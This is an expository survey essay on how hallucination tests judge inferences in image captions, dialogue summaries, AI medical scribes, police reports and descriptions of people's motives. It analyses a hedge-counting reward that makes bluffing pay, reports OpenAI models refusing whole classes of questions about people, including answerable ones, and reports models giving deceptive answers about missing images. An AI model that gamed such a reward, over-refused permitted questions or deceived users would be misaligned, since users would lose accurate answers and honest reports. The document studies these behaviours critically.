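A second penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't look at the evidence. A program counts hedging expressions, allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by

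exp(−0.1 × hedges above the allowance)

A 180-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. Seven hedges reduce the reward by 39%, even if the photograph shows a street in thick fog and every hedge is appropriate. The list of hedges also includes "about" and "around", so "about twenty people" counts as a hedge.

In one version of the reward, a caption starts at 1 and loses points for errors among the differences that the judge found. The worst errors, such as false statements, have a weight of 1.6, and omissions of secondary details have a weight of 1.25. Suppose there are ten differences, the model has used up its allowance of hedges, and the caption is otherwise faultless. A false statement lowers the reward to 0.90, omitting a detail that the reference mentions lowers it to about 0.92, and one more hedge lowers it to about 0.905. To maximize its expected reward, the model should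 therefore never add another hedge. It should state a detail flatly if that detail is more than about 22% likely to be right, and otherwise leave it out.

With only five differences, an error counts twice as much, and hedging is the best choice whenever the claim is less than about 52% likely to be right. So the penalty may encourage honest hedging for one picture and bluffing for another. The test on 160 images might not reveal the bluffing, because it ignores claims that the judge can't settle, however confidently the caption states them. *ClaimDiff-RL* warns that models may learn to hedge in ways the counter misses, but for inferences, bluffing seems at least as serious a risk.

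### When the reference leaves something out

A caption can also lose points for a detail that is visible and correct. If the reference says "fruit" and the caption says "apple", a judge who relies on the reference may conclude that the caption claims too much. Wang and colleagues assume that if people labelled something only as fruit, nobody could identify it more precisely, but perhaps the labellers didn't bother to be more specific. Their software also relied on a dictionary that lists "street" as a kind of road and "couple" as a kind of group, so it often flagged both words as too specific, although few readers would object to them.

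The newer tests try to avoid this by using the image to decide whether a claim is correct. Ye and colleagues instruct the judge not to reject a claim only because the reference omits it. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses the reference to suggest what to check and does not penalize correct additions.

Even so, the reference affects the result. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports what happened when the judge examined one model's captions with the human references and then without them:

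| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination | 111 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

The share of captions marked as containing a hallucination fell from 69% to 48% when the judge had no reference to compare them with, although the model had not changed. The judge evidently missed many errors without the reference. The instructions also differed somewhat between the two runs, so the missing reference may not explain the whole drop.

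During training, a poor reference can be worse than none. When Ye and colleagues replaced the GPT-5-mini references with older ones by GPT-4V, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8. When they kept the newer references but dropped the reward for recall, the score fell only to 51.8.

### One caption under eight rules

Suppose the man at the restaurant stove is holding a plainly red pan, and the girl next to him is watching it. Neither has a distinctive expression. A model writes:

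"A man is holding a pan. He is a chef, and the girl next to him is his daughter. He is probably proud of her. The pan is possibly red."

The table applies the written instructions to the five claims. A judge model might decide some of them differently.

| Rule | Holding a pan | Chef | Daughter | Probably proud | Possibly red | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, training | Pass | Error | Error | Error | Pass | 3 |
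| Ye and colleagues, evaluation | Pass | Pass | Error | Error | Pass | 2 |
| Mickus and colleagues, annotators | Pass | Pass | Error | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, ranking | Pass | Mild error | Mild error | Mild error | Pass | 3 |
| Ji and colleagues, pairs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, training | Pass | Pass | Error | Pass | Error | 2 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, test | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
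| Wang and colleagues | Pass | Error | Error | Error | Pass | 3 |

"Chef" fails the strict training rule because a person can point to the man and his hat but not to his job. Mickus and colleagues' annotators should find the occupation clear enough from the hat, apron and stove. The verdict on "daughter" in *ClaimDiff-RL*'s training rests on the assumption that the judge lists it as a difference from the reference. The verdicts for Wang and colleagues rest on the assumption that nouns such as "chef" and "daughter" count as invisible, as adjectives for occupations and relationships do.

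The eight rules give the same verdict only on the first claim. The caption's error rate ranges from 0% to 60% depending on the rule, and two rules can give the same rate while counting different claims as errors. Ye and colleagues' evaluation rule and *ClaimDiff-RL*'s training rule both give two errors, but the first counts "probably proud" as an error and the second counts "possibly red". A developer fixing the caption would remove a guess under the first rule and a needless hedge under the second.

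### Comparing published rates

A published hallucination rate therefore means little without the instructions used to measure it. If one captioner has a rate of 5% and another has 20%, the first may be more careful, or its test may have ignored claims like "daughter". A model's rate can also fall after training because the model hedges more or says less.

The result also depends on what a test counts. Under Mickus and colleagues' rule, 20% of the claims in the caption about the chef are errors. The same caption would score 100% on a test that measures the share of captions with at least one error, and 1 on a test that counts errors per caption. Wang and colleagues' 65% is a share of captions, so comparing it with an error rate per claim would make VinVL look far worse than it was.

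Results from different judges may not be comparable either, even when the instructions are identical. Ji and colleagues compared captions by Qwen3-VL-32B with those of a smaller model in the same family. The larger model won 60.8% of the comparisons when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, but 50.7% when GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same captions under the same instructions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5.2's counts of hallucinations per caption had a correlation of only 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. Three human experts found 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts correct, so its averages may still be useful for comparing models under the same set-up.

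The safest way to compare the two models is to score their captions on the same test, with the same judge and references. Scoring them under both a strict rule and a looser one would be even more informative. For the chef caption, precision is 40% under Ye and colleagues' training rule and 60% under their evaluation rule, because only the evaluation rule accepts the claim "he is a chef", which the picture supports but does not show. Across many captions, the gap between the two scores would estimate how much of a model's output is justified inference, which a single hallucination rate can't measure.

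## Where tests of summaries and records draw the line

Checking a model's summary of a conversation against what the speakers said can be difficult, even though both consist of words. People who know each other leave a lot unsaid, and an outsider may need some of it to follow what happened.

### "Their son"

In a short chat, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and tells her he has to stay late at work. She asks about Johnny. She has to work late too, and she points out that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, wrote in its summary that "their son Johnny" had to be picked up, although neither Greg nor Betsy calls Johnny their son.

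*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses this example to introduce *circumstantial inference*, its term for a statement that a conversation supports circumstantially but not directly. The researchers had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarize dialogues from SAMSum, a collection of everyday chats invented by linguists, and DialogSum, a collection of real spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers marked the shortest stretches of each summary that misrepresented the dialogue or added something it didn't support. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences. One of the researchers, a linguist, then sorted the marked passages by type of error.

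About 23% of GPT-4's summaries of conversations contained an inconsistency, while earlier work had found fewer than 5% for a similar model's summaries of news articles. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two language models' errors, but only 1% of those by BART, an older and much smaller model trained for summarization. More than half of the older models' errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with about 17% for the language models. So as models got better at following conversations, plausible additions made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

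Ferracane and colleagues defend some of these additions with an argument from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so it would be odd for either of them to add "our son". They would also leave the relationship unstated if he were a nephew or a grandson they were looking after, so the omission isn't evidence either way. The support for inferring that he is their son comes from "honey", the kindergarten and the fixed days, which together make it a fairly good default.

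Another summary in the study has weaker support. Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible, but Greg also calls his partner "honey", and adults play video games. So the category includes both good inferences and rather poor ones.

They add that the importance of such an inference depends on the setting. Guessing that two people are related matters less than guessing, from talk about blood sugar, that a patient has diabetes. Grice's argument also applies to the second case, because a doctor and a patient who both know about the diabetes have no reason to announce it. But people discuss blood sugar for other reasons, such as pregnancy or a course of steroids, and a wrong diagnosis can affect treatment. An inference should therefore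 be more probable before it is stated flatly if a mistake would do more harm.

Automatic checkers had trouble detecting the language models' errors. When Ferracane and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent with the dialogue, it scored 60–62% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Giving it a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference, raised the score to 68–70%.

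### Labels for doubtful additions

FaithBench, the benchmark by Bao and colleagues, separates benign additions from *unwanted* ones, which contradict the passage or lack support. A third label, *questionable*, covers cases that people may classify differently. "Their son" could be benign or questionable, and annotators had trouble agreeing on the questionable cases.

Developers have since used these labels to build automatic judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best judge model reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, which is the average of its accuracy on summaries with hallucinations and its accuracy on those without. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from this kind of judge, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The judge is probably more accurate on ordinary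 summaries, because FaithBench consists of unusually hard cases, but its mistakes could easily account for small differences between models.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, think FaithBench's labels are too vague. In one FaithBench passage, the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators accepted this as consistent with the passage, although the year can't be inferred from the passage alone. Ding and colleagues therefore ask first what the passage implies by itself, then what it implies together with outside facts. An annotator who relies on an outside fact has to cite a reliable web page for it.

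They applied this test to 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models:

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The passage implies it and has an equivalent for each part | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The passage implies it, but less directly | 13% |
| Out-dependent | The passage implies it only together with outside facts | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither the passage nor outside facts support it | 12% |
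| Contradicting | The passage implies the opposite | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings get different labels | Under 1% |

A typical out-dependent sentence states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters when the passage mentions only that he wore a green jacket, which golf fans know is given to the winner. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were fabricated or contradicted the passage, and 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A test that counted every addition as a hallucination would give GPT-5 a hallucination rate several times higher than a test that accepted well-known facts.

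The out-dependent label doesn't cover the claim that Johnny is the couple's son. It requires the passage and outside facts together to make a claim certain, and no fact about couples and kindergartens makes this one certain. Under the written definition, "their son" is therefore fabricated, just as a made-up surname would be. Ding and colleagues draw a clearer line than FaithBench by leaving almost no room for default assumptions.

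Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, instead set aside sentences that are faithful on one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful on another. Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries and identified 131 as ambiguous, 29% of them because of implicit reasoning. The paper's example of implicit reasoning is a summary that said parents "jumped in" to a pit, when the source reported only that they rescued their boy from it. The summary seems more unwarranted than ambiguous, because the parents could have climbed down or reached in from the edge.

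When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic evaluators agreed better with the human labels. Removing these sentences is useful for comparing evaluators, but it also excludes many of the inferences that are hardest to judge.

The human labels are not fixed either. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked at summaries from two older benchmarks for which two models' verdicts conflicted with the original label. When the two models agreed, human adjudicators sided with them in 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they used their own definitions of hallucination.

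### "Do not infer"

Some recent tests specify in their instructions which inferences are allowed. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), which concerns summaries of dialogues, instructs its judge to accept any "reasonable inference" from the transcript and to count an addition as an error only if it is "genuine fabrication". "Their son" would probably pass. *AgenticSum* (2026), which concerns clinical summaries, treats a statement as hallucinated unless the source supports it explicitly and unambiguously, so "their son" would fail.

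Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard whose prompt tells models to summarize using only the passage and adds, "Do not infer." On more than 7,700 articles, Vectara's detector flagged 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro and over 10% of those by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all leading models of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The stronger models may have inferred more despite the instruction, or they may have made more plain mistakes, but the leaderboard doesn't separate the two.

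The choice of rule has an even larger effect in medicine. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) studied machine-written notes on 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When a model judge flagged anything not directly stated in the conversation, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the judge accepted any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Under the second rule, the judge could also look things up in a medical database and check each claim against all parts of the note, so the rule about inference may not explain the whole drop.

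Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells medical documentation software and benefits from a lower rate, but their argument is serious. If a patient has taken ibuprofen daily for six months and has burning stomach pain after meals, a doctor would normally consider an ulcer, and a note that omitted the possibility would be less useful. Vachhani and colleagues accept "likely" peptic ulcer disease as an inference from similar evidence.

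Their line between inference and "speculated overreach" is less convincing. The example of overreach is a family history of diabetes in the note of a patient who reported no family history. That contradicts the conversation, so the example doesn't help with claims that are plausible but thinly supported. The judge also accepts "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. But a patient with normal vital signs can be in severe pain, and the phrase usually describes how the patient looked to the clinician. The rule therefore lets a model add an observation that nobody reported making.

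### Examinations by telephone

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, some were American encounters, and the researchers wrote the rest. They told two AI reviewers to reject each suspected error if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31% of the 565 notes. Two clinicians, working separately, later checked 33 of the surviving errors and upheld 32.

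Two of the three scribes documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 13 distinct errors of this kind in 10 consultations. They can't give a rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone.

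Doctors who see a patient about a rash normally look at it, so an ordinary clinic visit would give a scribe some grounds to infer that an examination took place, though not to supply the findings. This appointment was a telephone call, and the clinician had said so, which removed those grounds. The rash may have been as described, since the patient had talked about it, but the claim that a clinician had seen it was fabricated.

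Other additions in the notes need different verdicts:

| In the consultation | In the note | Default or invention? |
|---|---|---|
| The pain "started yesterday" | It began on 9 August 2026 | A strict consequence if the scribe knows the date of the visit, but the scribe used the date of the test |
| An ECG, a heart test, still has to be arranged | The ECG took place in clinic that day | An invention, because a planned test is evidence that it hasn't happened yet |
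| The patient gives his name as John Smith | "A 32-year-old woman" | An invention that goes against the normal default |
| The patient's name is inaudible | The patient is called "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | An invention |
| The answer to a question about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin | An invention that could keep aspirin from someone having a heart attack |

In the identity errors, the scribes filled a gap with a specific detail instead of flagging it. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes flagged gaps, so their results don't show whether flagging or filling was more common. The scribes in this test didn't have the patient's name and sex, which a hospital system could supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 25% of the notes still had an error.

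The error rate depended heavily on the instructions to the reviewer. One model upheld 9% of a sample of the suspected errors when told to reject whatever it could, and 79% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes judged to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%. A "lenient" judge of medical notes can therefore find fewer errors if it is lenient towards inferences, as in the study by Vachhani and colleagues, or more if it readily accepts suspected errors.

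The strict reviewers were also least likely to uphold a suspected error when doing so required a judgement about evidence. They upheld 25% of suspected fabrications, but only 8% of suspected cases of history being presented as an examination and 4.5% of suspected cases of plans or possibilities being presented as facts. The 31% may therefore underestimate how common unwarranted inferences are.

Scribes in real clinics have similar faults. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback in a large American hospital system, where some doctors complained of fabricated diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations. Only 55 of the 470 doctors who used one of the scribes left written comments on particular visits, so the comments can't provide an error rate. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening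 scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and one doctor complained that the scribe had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described having had cancer. The patient's history may have made the advice plausible, but it would still be a mistake to attribute it to a cardiologist who hadn't given it.

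Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Much lower figures often use a different unit, such as sentences instead of notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a study of 12,999 sentences found hallucinations in 1.47% of them and judged 44% of those hallucinations significant. At that rate, if each note had 25 sentences and errors were independent, about 31% of notes would contain at least one hallucination.

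Some gaps are unavoidable because a scribe works from sound. According to an article in The Hospitalist, it can document only what someone says aloud and misses what a doctor notices silently. Good Morning America reports that some doctors now describe their findings as they go, although this can worry an anxious patient during an uncomfortable examination. If the doctor says nothing about the heart, a scribe has no good basis for writing that it sounded normal, even though most hearts do.

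The main safeguard is that a clinician reads and signs the note. Doctors in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submitting it. In late 2025, Dai and colleagues still found it unclear whether American regulators would treat scribes as medical devices.

### Earlier scans and police reports

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones and write phrases such as "unchanged since the previous examination". A model trained on their reports may write the same phrases even when given only one image. Vignav Ramesh, Nathan Chi and Pranav Rajpurkar described this problem in 2022 and traced it to the training data. They used language models to remove references to earlier scans from a large set of chest X-ray reports, then trained a model on the edited reports.

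"Unchanged" is an invention because it gives the result of a comparison that nobody made, even though an earlier scan may well exist, since many hospital patients have had an X-ray before. It could also do harm, because a doctor may worry less about a shadow on the lung that seems to have been there for years. Removing the word from the training data makes this mistake less likely, but the radiologist still gets no notice that a comparison is missing.

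Police reports raise the same problem, with higher stakes for the people in them. In 2024 Axon, a maker of body cameras, introduced Draft One, a program that turns the cameras' audio into a draft report. It leaves bracketed placeholders for details the officer needs to add, and the officer must review and sign the result. Placeholders are a good way to handle gaps the program detects, but they don't help when it has already filled a gap. That year the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police not to submit reports written with AI. The office mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene.

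Suppose an officer shouts "stop resisting" and the draft states that the suspect resisted. The recording supports only the claim that the officer shouted those words. Officers often shout this at people who are resisting, but the court may have to decide whether this suspect was, and the officer has an interest in the answer. The draft should quote the words and leave the rest to the officer's testimony.

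Utah and California have passed laws on police reports written with generative AI. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and a statement by the author that they have checked the text. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first draft and a record of which footage the program used. A defence lawyer could then compare the draft with the recording and find details that the program added. Neither law requires the report itself to show which details are inferences.

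### Why records need a stricter rule

The most obvious reason for a stricter rule for records, though not the only one, is that mistakes in them can do more harm. If GPT-4 is wrong about Johnny, someone gets a false impression of a family's evening. A wrong allergy in a medical record can change a patient's treatment, and a wrong sentence in a police report can help to convict someone.

The heading an entry appears under in a medical record affects what the entry means. Doctors expect the "Examination" section to contain what a clinician saw, heard or felt, so "Rash on the left arm" in that section means both that the patient has a rash and that a clinician observed it. General knowledge and the patient's own account may support the presence of a rash, but they can't replace the clinician's observation.

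Gaps are also more useful in a record than in a casual summary. If the allergy field is blank, the next nurse will probably ask, but a plausible entry gives the nurse no reason to. Leaving out that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son makes a summary less helpful, and a reader who doesn't know how they are related will rarely try to find out.

People and models also use existing records to write new ones. Once an invented aspirin allergy is in a patient's file, a later summary can repeat it, and a test that compares the summary with the file will find no error.

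A stricter rule could still allow inference. A scribe could suggest an ulcer to the doctor and leave it out of the assessment until the doctor accepts it. That would keep most of what Vachhani and colleagues value without attributing to the doctor a conclusion they haven't accepted. A record of an examination is different, because the doctor's agreement can't make it true if the examination never happened.

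## Motives, occupations and relationships

When a model describes a manager's memo as written "to shift blame", readers can't check the claim, because the manager's reasons aren't in the memo. A patient can tell the doctor that a note lists the wrong allergy, but the manager may never see the description. Guesses about people's jobs and relationships are also hard to check from a picture, but someone could check them against a staff list or ask a family member. Often there is no way to confirm a motive, and a wrong guess can make someone lose a colleague's trust.

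### Many motives fit one memo

Someone who sees wet pavement and concludes that it has rained is choosing the hypothesis that best explains what she sees. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this *inference to the best explanation* in 1965. Roughly, a good explanation was fairly probable to begin with and makes the evidence more likely than its rivals do. Rain does well on both counts. A street-cleaning lorry would also wet the pavement but would leave the roofs dry.

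A well-known objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a bad one, because the true explanation may not be among those considered. The possible explanations for wet pavement are few and familiar. But a manager who writes down another team's delivery dates might want to shift blame, keep a record, answer a question from the director, or argue for more realistic deadlines, or might have a reason that only people in that office would understand.

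Even with a complete list of motives, the memo would give a describer little help in choosing between them. Suppose the manager had one main motive, either shifting blame or keeping a record, and the describer initially puts the chance of blame-shifting at 25%. Suppose also that a blame-shifter would include the two dates 90% of the time, and a record-keeper 80% of the time. Seeing the dates then multiplies the odds of blame-shifting, initially 1 to 3, by 90/80. This raises its probability to about 27%, an increase of only two percentage points, even though the dates made "to shift blame" a tempting description.

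Another fact might be much stronger evidence. Suppose the manager's own team also missed a deadline and the memo leaves this out. If blame-shifters would leave it out 80% of the time and record-keepers 10%, the odds that the manager is shifting blame rise another eightfold and the probability reaches 75%. These numbers are invented, but the two kinds of evidence do differ in strength, and a model that has only the memo has no information about the other missed deadline.

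Inferring a motive is harder than the wet pavement case for two further reasons. First, people hide their motives. A manager who wants to shift blame has good reason to write what a manager who only wanted a record would write. Second, people can have several motives at once. The manager may want a record, be annoyed with the other team and worry about the director's reaction, without knowing which mattered most. "Written to shift blame" suggests a main purpose, so it could be false even if the manager had blame in mind.

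### What the memo supports

"Why did the manager write this?" can be a question about the memo's stated purpose, its function, its likely effect or the manager's private motive. In this example, the memo opens, "This memo explains why the launch has moved from April to May," and says that the launch moved because the other team's part, due on 3 March, arrived on 24 March. The manager sent it to the director.

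| Subject | Evidence needed | Sentence the memo permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The memo's own words | "The manager writes that the memo is to explain the new launch date." |
| Function | Its wording and form, and the sender's position | "The manager reports the delay to the director and attributes it to the other team's late delivery." |
| Likely effect | Who will read it and what they already know | "A reader with no other information would probably hold the other team responsible." |
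| Private motive | What the manager knew and wanted, from drafts, messages, conduct or the manager's own account | None |

The stated purpose is observed content, but the description should keep "the manager writes", because people sometimes misstate their purposes.

A document's function is easiest to see in a notice of dismissal. A letter telling an employee that her job ends on 30 June dismisses her if the signer has the authority to do so. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such language *performative*, because using the words in the right circumstances performs the act. A describer can therefore call it "a letter of dismissal" without knowing the signer's state of mind, though she should still look for defeaters, such as a missing signature. But the letter's function doesn't show why the firm dismissed the employee. If the letter mentions a restructuring and the employee suspects revenge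 for a complaint, someone would have to look for evidence outside the letter, such as whether the firm also dismissed people who hadn't complained.

The memo contains the word "because", so a description can say that it attributes the delay to the other team. If the memo gave only the two dates, "attributes" would be an inference, though a fairly good one, since someone who mentions a late delivery while explaining a delay normally means that the delivery caused it.

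The sentence about the likely effect is a forecast, and it would be wrong if the director already knew that both teams were late. It also doesn't show the motive, since a memo written to keep a record would have much the same effect on its readers.

"To shift blame" also implies that the other team wasn't really responsible, since blame can be shifted only if it belonged somewhere else. The memo doesn't support this either. If the late delivery did cause the delay, the manager blamed the right team.

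Evidence from outside the memo could change the conclusion. For example, the manager might have written to a colleague the day before, "Make sure the director sees this was them, not us." A describer who has that message could quote it next to the memo. She would hardly need to add a sentence about motive, and readers could judge whether the manager was hiding something or was simply right.

### When a falsehood becomes a "lie"

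Journalists have long argued about when to use the word "lie", because it makes a claim about the speaker's mind. In January 2017 The New York Times used it in a headline about President Donald Trump's claim that illegal votes had cost him the popular vote. NPR, the American public radio network, chose not to use the word for his false statements. Its reporter Mary Louise Kelly explained that the dictionary definition of a lie involves an intent to deceive, and that she could not see into Trump's head. Gerard Baker, then the editor of The Wall Street Journal, had made a similar point earlier that month.

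The case for restraint in calling a false statement a lie is that a reporter can usually document that the statement is false but not that the speaker knew it, since the speaker may have sincerely believed it. NPR's editors also worried that the word "lie" would drive away listeners, who might then miss the evidence that the statement was false.

Those who favour the word reply that evidence can show intent. Juries decide what defendants knew and intended, often from circumstantial evidence. Avoiding the word can also mislead readers, because "misstatement" suggests an honest mistake even when the reporter has good evidence that it wasn't one.

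Both sides have a point, and the evidence in each case should decide. Repeating a claim after a correction is common but rather weak evidence of lying, because the speaker may not believe the correction. Evidence of what the speaker knew at the time is much better. In April 2018 Trump told reporters that he did not know about a $130,000 payment to the actress Stormy Daniels. That August his former lawyer, Michael Cohen, pleaded guilty and told a court that he had arranged hush-money payments at the candidate's direction. Glenn Kessler, The Washington Post's fact-checker, had until then avoided calling Trump's false claims lies, but he used the word for the denials about the payments.

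Calling a statement a lie is a weaker claim than saying the speaker made it to shift blame. A lie requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and wanted others to believe it, but the speaker might have wanted this for any number of reasons. Evidence that justifies "lie" may therefore not be enough to support a statement about motive.

A model that summarizes a speech can often give readers what they need without using the word "lied": "The mayor said the bridge was safe. Engineers had sent her a report two days earlier that called it unsafe." This wording rightly leaves open whether the mayor had read the report.

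### Tests of reading minds

Models can do well on tests of what a character in a story believes or means. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In one such task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model must infer that a person who has seen only the label expects chocolate. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman had found in 2023 that the older GPT-3.5 gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. The model had applied a sound default, that people trust labels, but missed that this person could see the popcorn.

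A team led by James Strachan compared language models with 1,907 people in 2024. GPT-4 did about as well as people, or better, at recognizing false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it, such as insulting curtains the host has just bought. When the researchers asked whether the speaker knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell. When they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it chose correctly. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

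This caution lost GPT-4 points on the test, but it would have been appropriate for the memo. A test story contains enough clues to settle the answer, which the test's designers fix in advance, but nobody has an answer key for the manager's motive. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they would presumably do better on the stories. But if a memo is about equally likely under two motives, even a better reader can only recognize that it doesn't show which one the manager had.

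### "What job does she have?"

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that can process images, uses the term *ungrounded inferences* for inferences that the user's image or text does not justify. Its examples are answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. "Ungrounded" here means roughly the same as "unwarranted", and OpenAI adds that such inferences can reinforce biases.

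Early versions of the model had given the company reason to worry because they often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between options and explain the choice. When testers asked the model to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight and on body positivity.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people. If a user sent a photograph and asked for the person's personality type, the desired answer was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." In internal tests, the model refused 100% of these requests. OpenAI called the refusals "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

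Refusing these questions was conservative in that it prevented bad guesses, but it treated a type of question as if the evidence were always missing. Most photographs don't show what job a person has, as OpenAI acknowledged with the word "typically", but one with a legible badge that reads "Registered Nurse" does. The 100% figure can't show how the model handled such a badge, because the test counted refusals of questions the model was supposed to refuse. A model that refused every question about people would have had the same score.

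A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) made a finer distinction for voices. It classed an inference as ungrounded if the audio alone could not determine the answer, and its examples included a speaker's occupation, intelligence, personality, religion and criminal history. GPT-4o was to refuse to make these inferences. The card put accent and nationality in a separate category, *sensitive trait attribution*, because the audio could plausibly reveal them. For these, the model was to give a hedged answer, such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British ..."

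That sentence is a good model for descriptions because it names the evidence and claims no more than the evidence supports. Nationality fits the category less well, because a listener can hear a British accent, but the speaker may hold an Irish, Indian or American passport.

Training raised the share of correct responses across the two categories from 60% to 84%. The figure counts two opposite mistakes together, answering a question about intelligence and refusing one about an accent, so it doesn't show which was more common. OpenAI reported the two separately for requests to identify speakers. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 83% of those it should have complied with, such as requests to name the source of a famous quotation. A test that counted only correct refusals would have missed the failures on permitted requests.

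### True guesses can also do harm

OpenAI's rules for GPT-4V restricted even some guesses that the model was likely to get right. The company tested how well the model recognized age, race and gender and found similar performance across groups, but still had it refuse most questions about these traits. It also trained the model not to name people in photographs, including celebrities, and reported that the model refused more than 98% of the time. OpenAI's stated reasons included privacy and the harm that such tools can do even when they are equally accurate for everyone.

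The earlier rule for deciding whether to state something assumed that only a false statement does harm. A true one can too. If two men hold hands at the edge of a party photograph and a caption calls them a couple, it may be right and still reveal their relationship to a hostile employer. Let *d* be the harm that a statement does when it is true, with *b* and *c* again standing for the benefit if it is true and the cost if it is false. The expected value becomes *p*(*b* − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*c*. As long as *b* is greater than *d*, it is positive when

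*p* > *c* / (*b* − *d* + *c*)

Suppose a false statement does four times as much harm as a true one does good. A statement should then be at least 80% likely to be true before it is made. If the truth would also do half as much harm as good, that threshold rises to about 89%. If the truth would do as much harm as good, no probability is high enough, and better evidence won't help.

Refusals to answer questions about people have two different justifications, lack of evidence and privacy. A photograph can't provide a good answer to "What is her personality type?" It may provide one to "Who is she?", which is why OpenAI didn't want the model to answer that question. A describer who treats both as problems of uncertainty will want to add "probably" to the woman's name, which doesn't protect her privacy.

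### The rules since 2025

OpenAI kept training its models to refuse ungrounded inferences for some time. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from April 2025, OpenAI used the same definition and the same question about a woman's job. The models' scores for refusing were:

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts designed to defeat the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.81 |
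| o1 (older) | 0.95 | 0.82 |

In August 2025, OpenAI changed its general approach to refusals. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes *safe completions*, a training approach based on whether the model's answer is safe rather than on whether the model should answer or refuse the request. OpenAI developed this mainly for dangerous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but the reasoning applies equally well to questions about people, because a question like "What job does she have?" can get a harmful or a harmless answer.

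GPT-5's training also rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do a task, including when a user asked about an image that wasn't there. On questions about charts that had been removed, deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. GPT-5 still described other kinds of missing images in the tests in *Mirage*. But the drop suggests that developers can teach a model to respond to missing evidence without having it refuse a whole class of questions.

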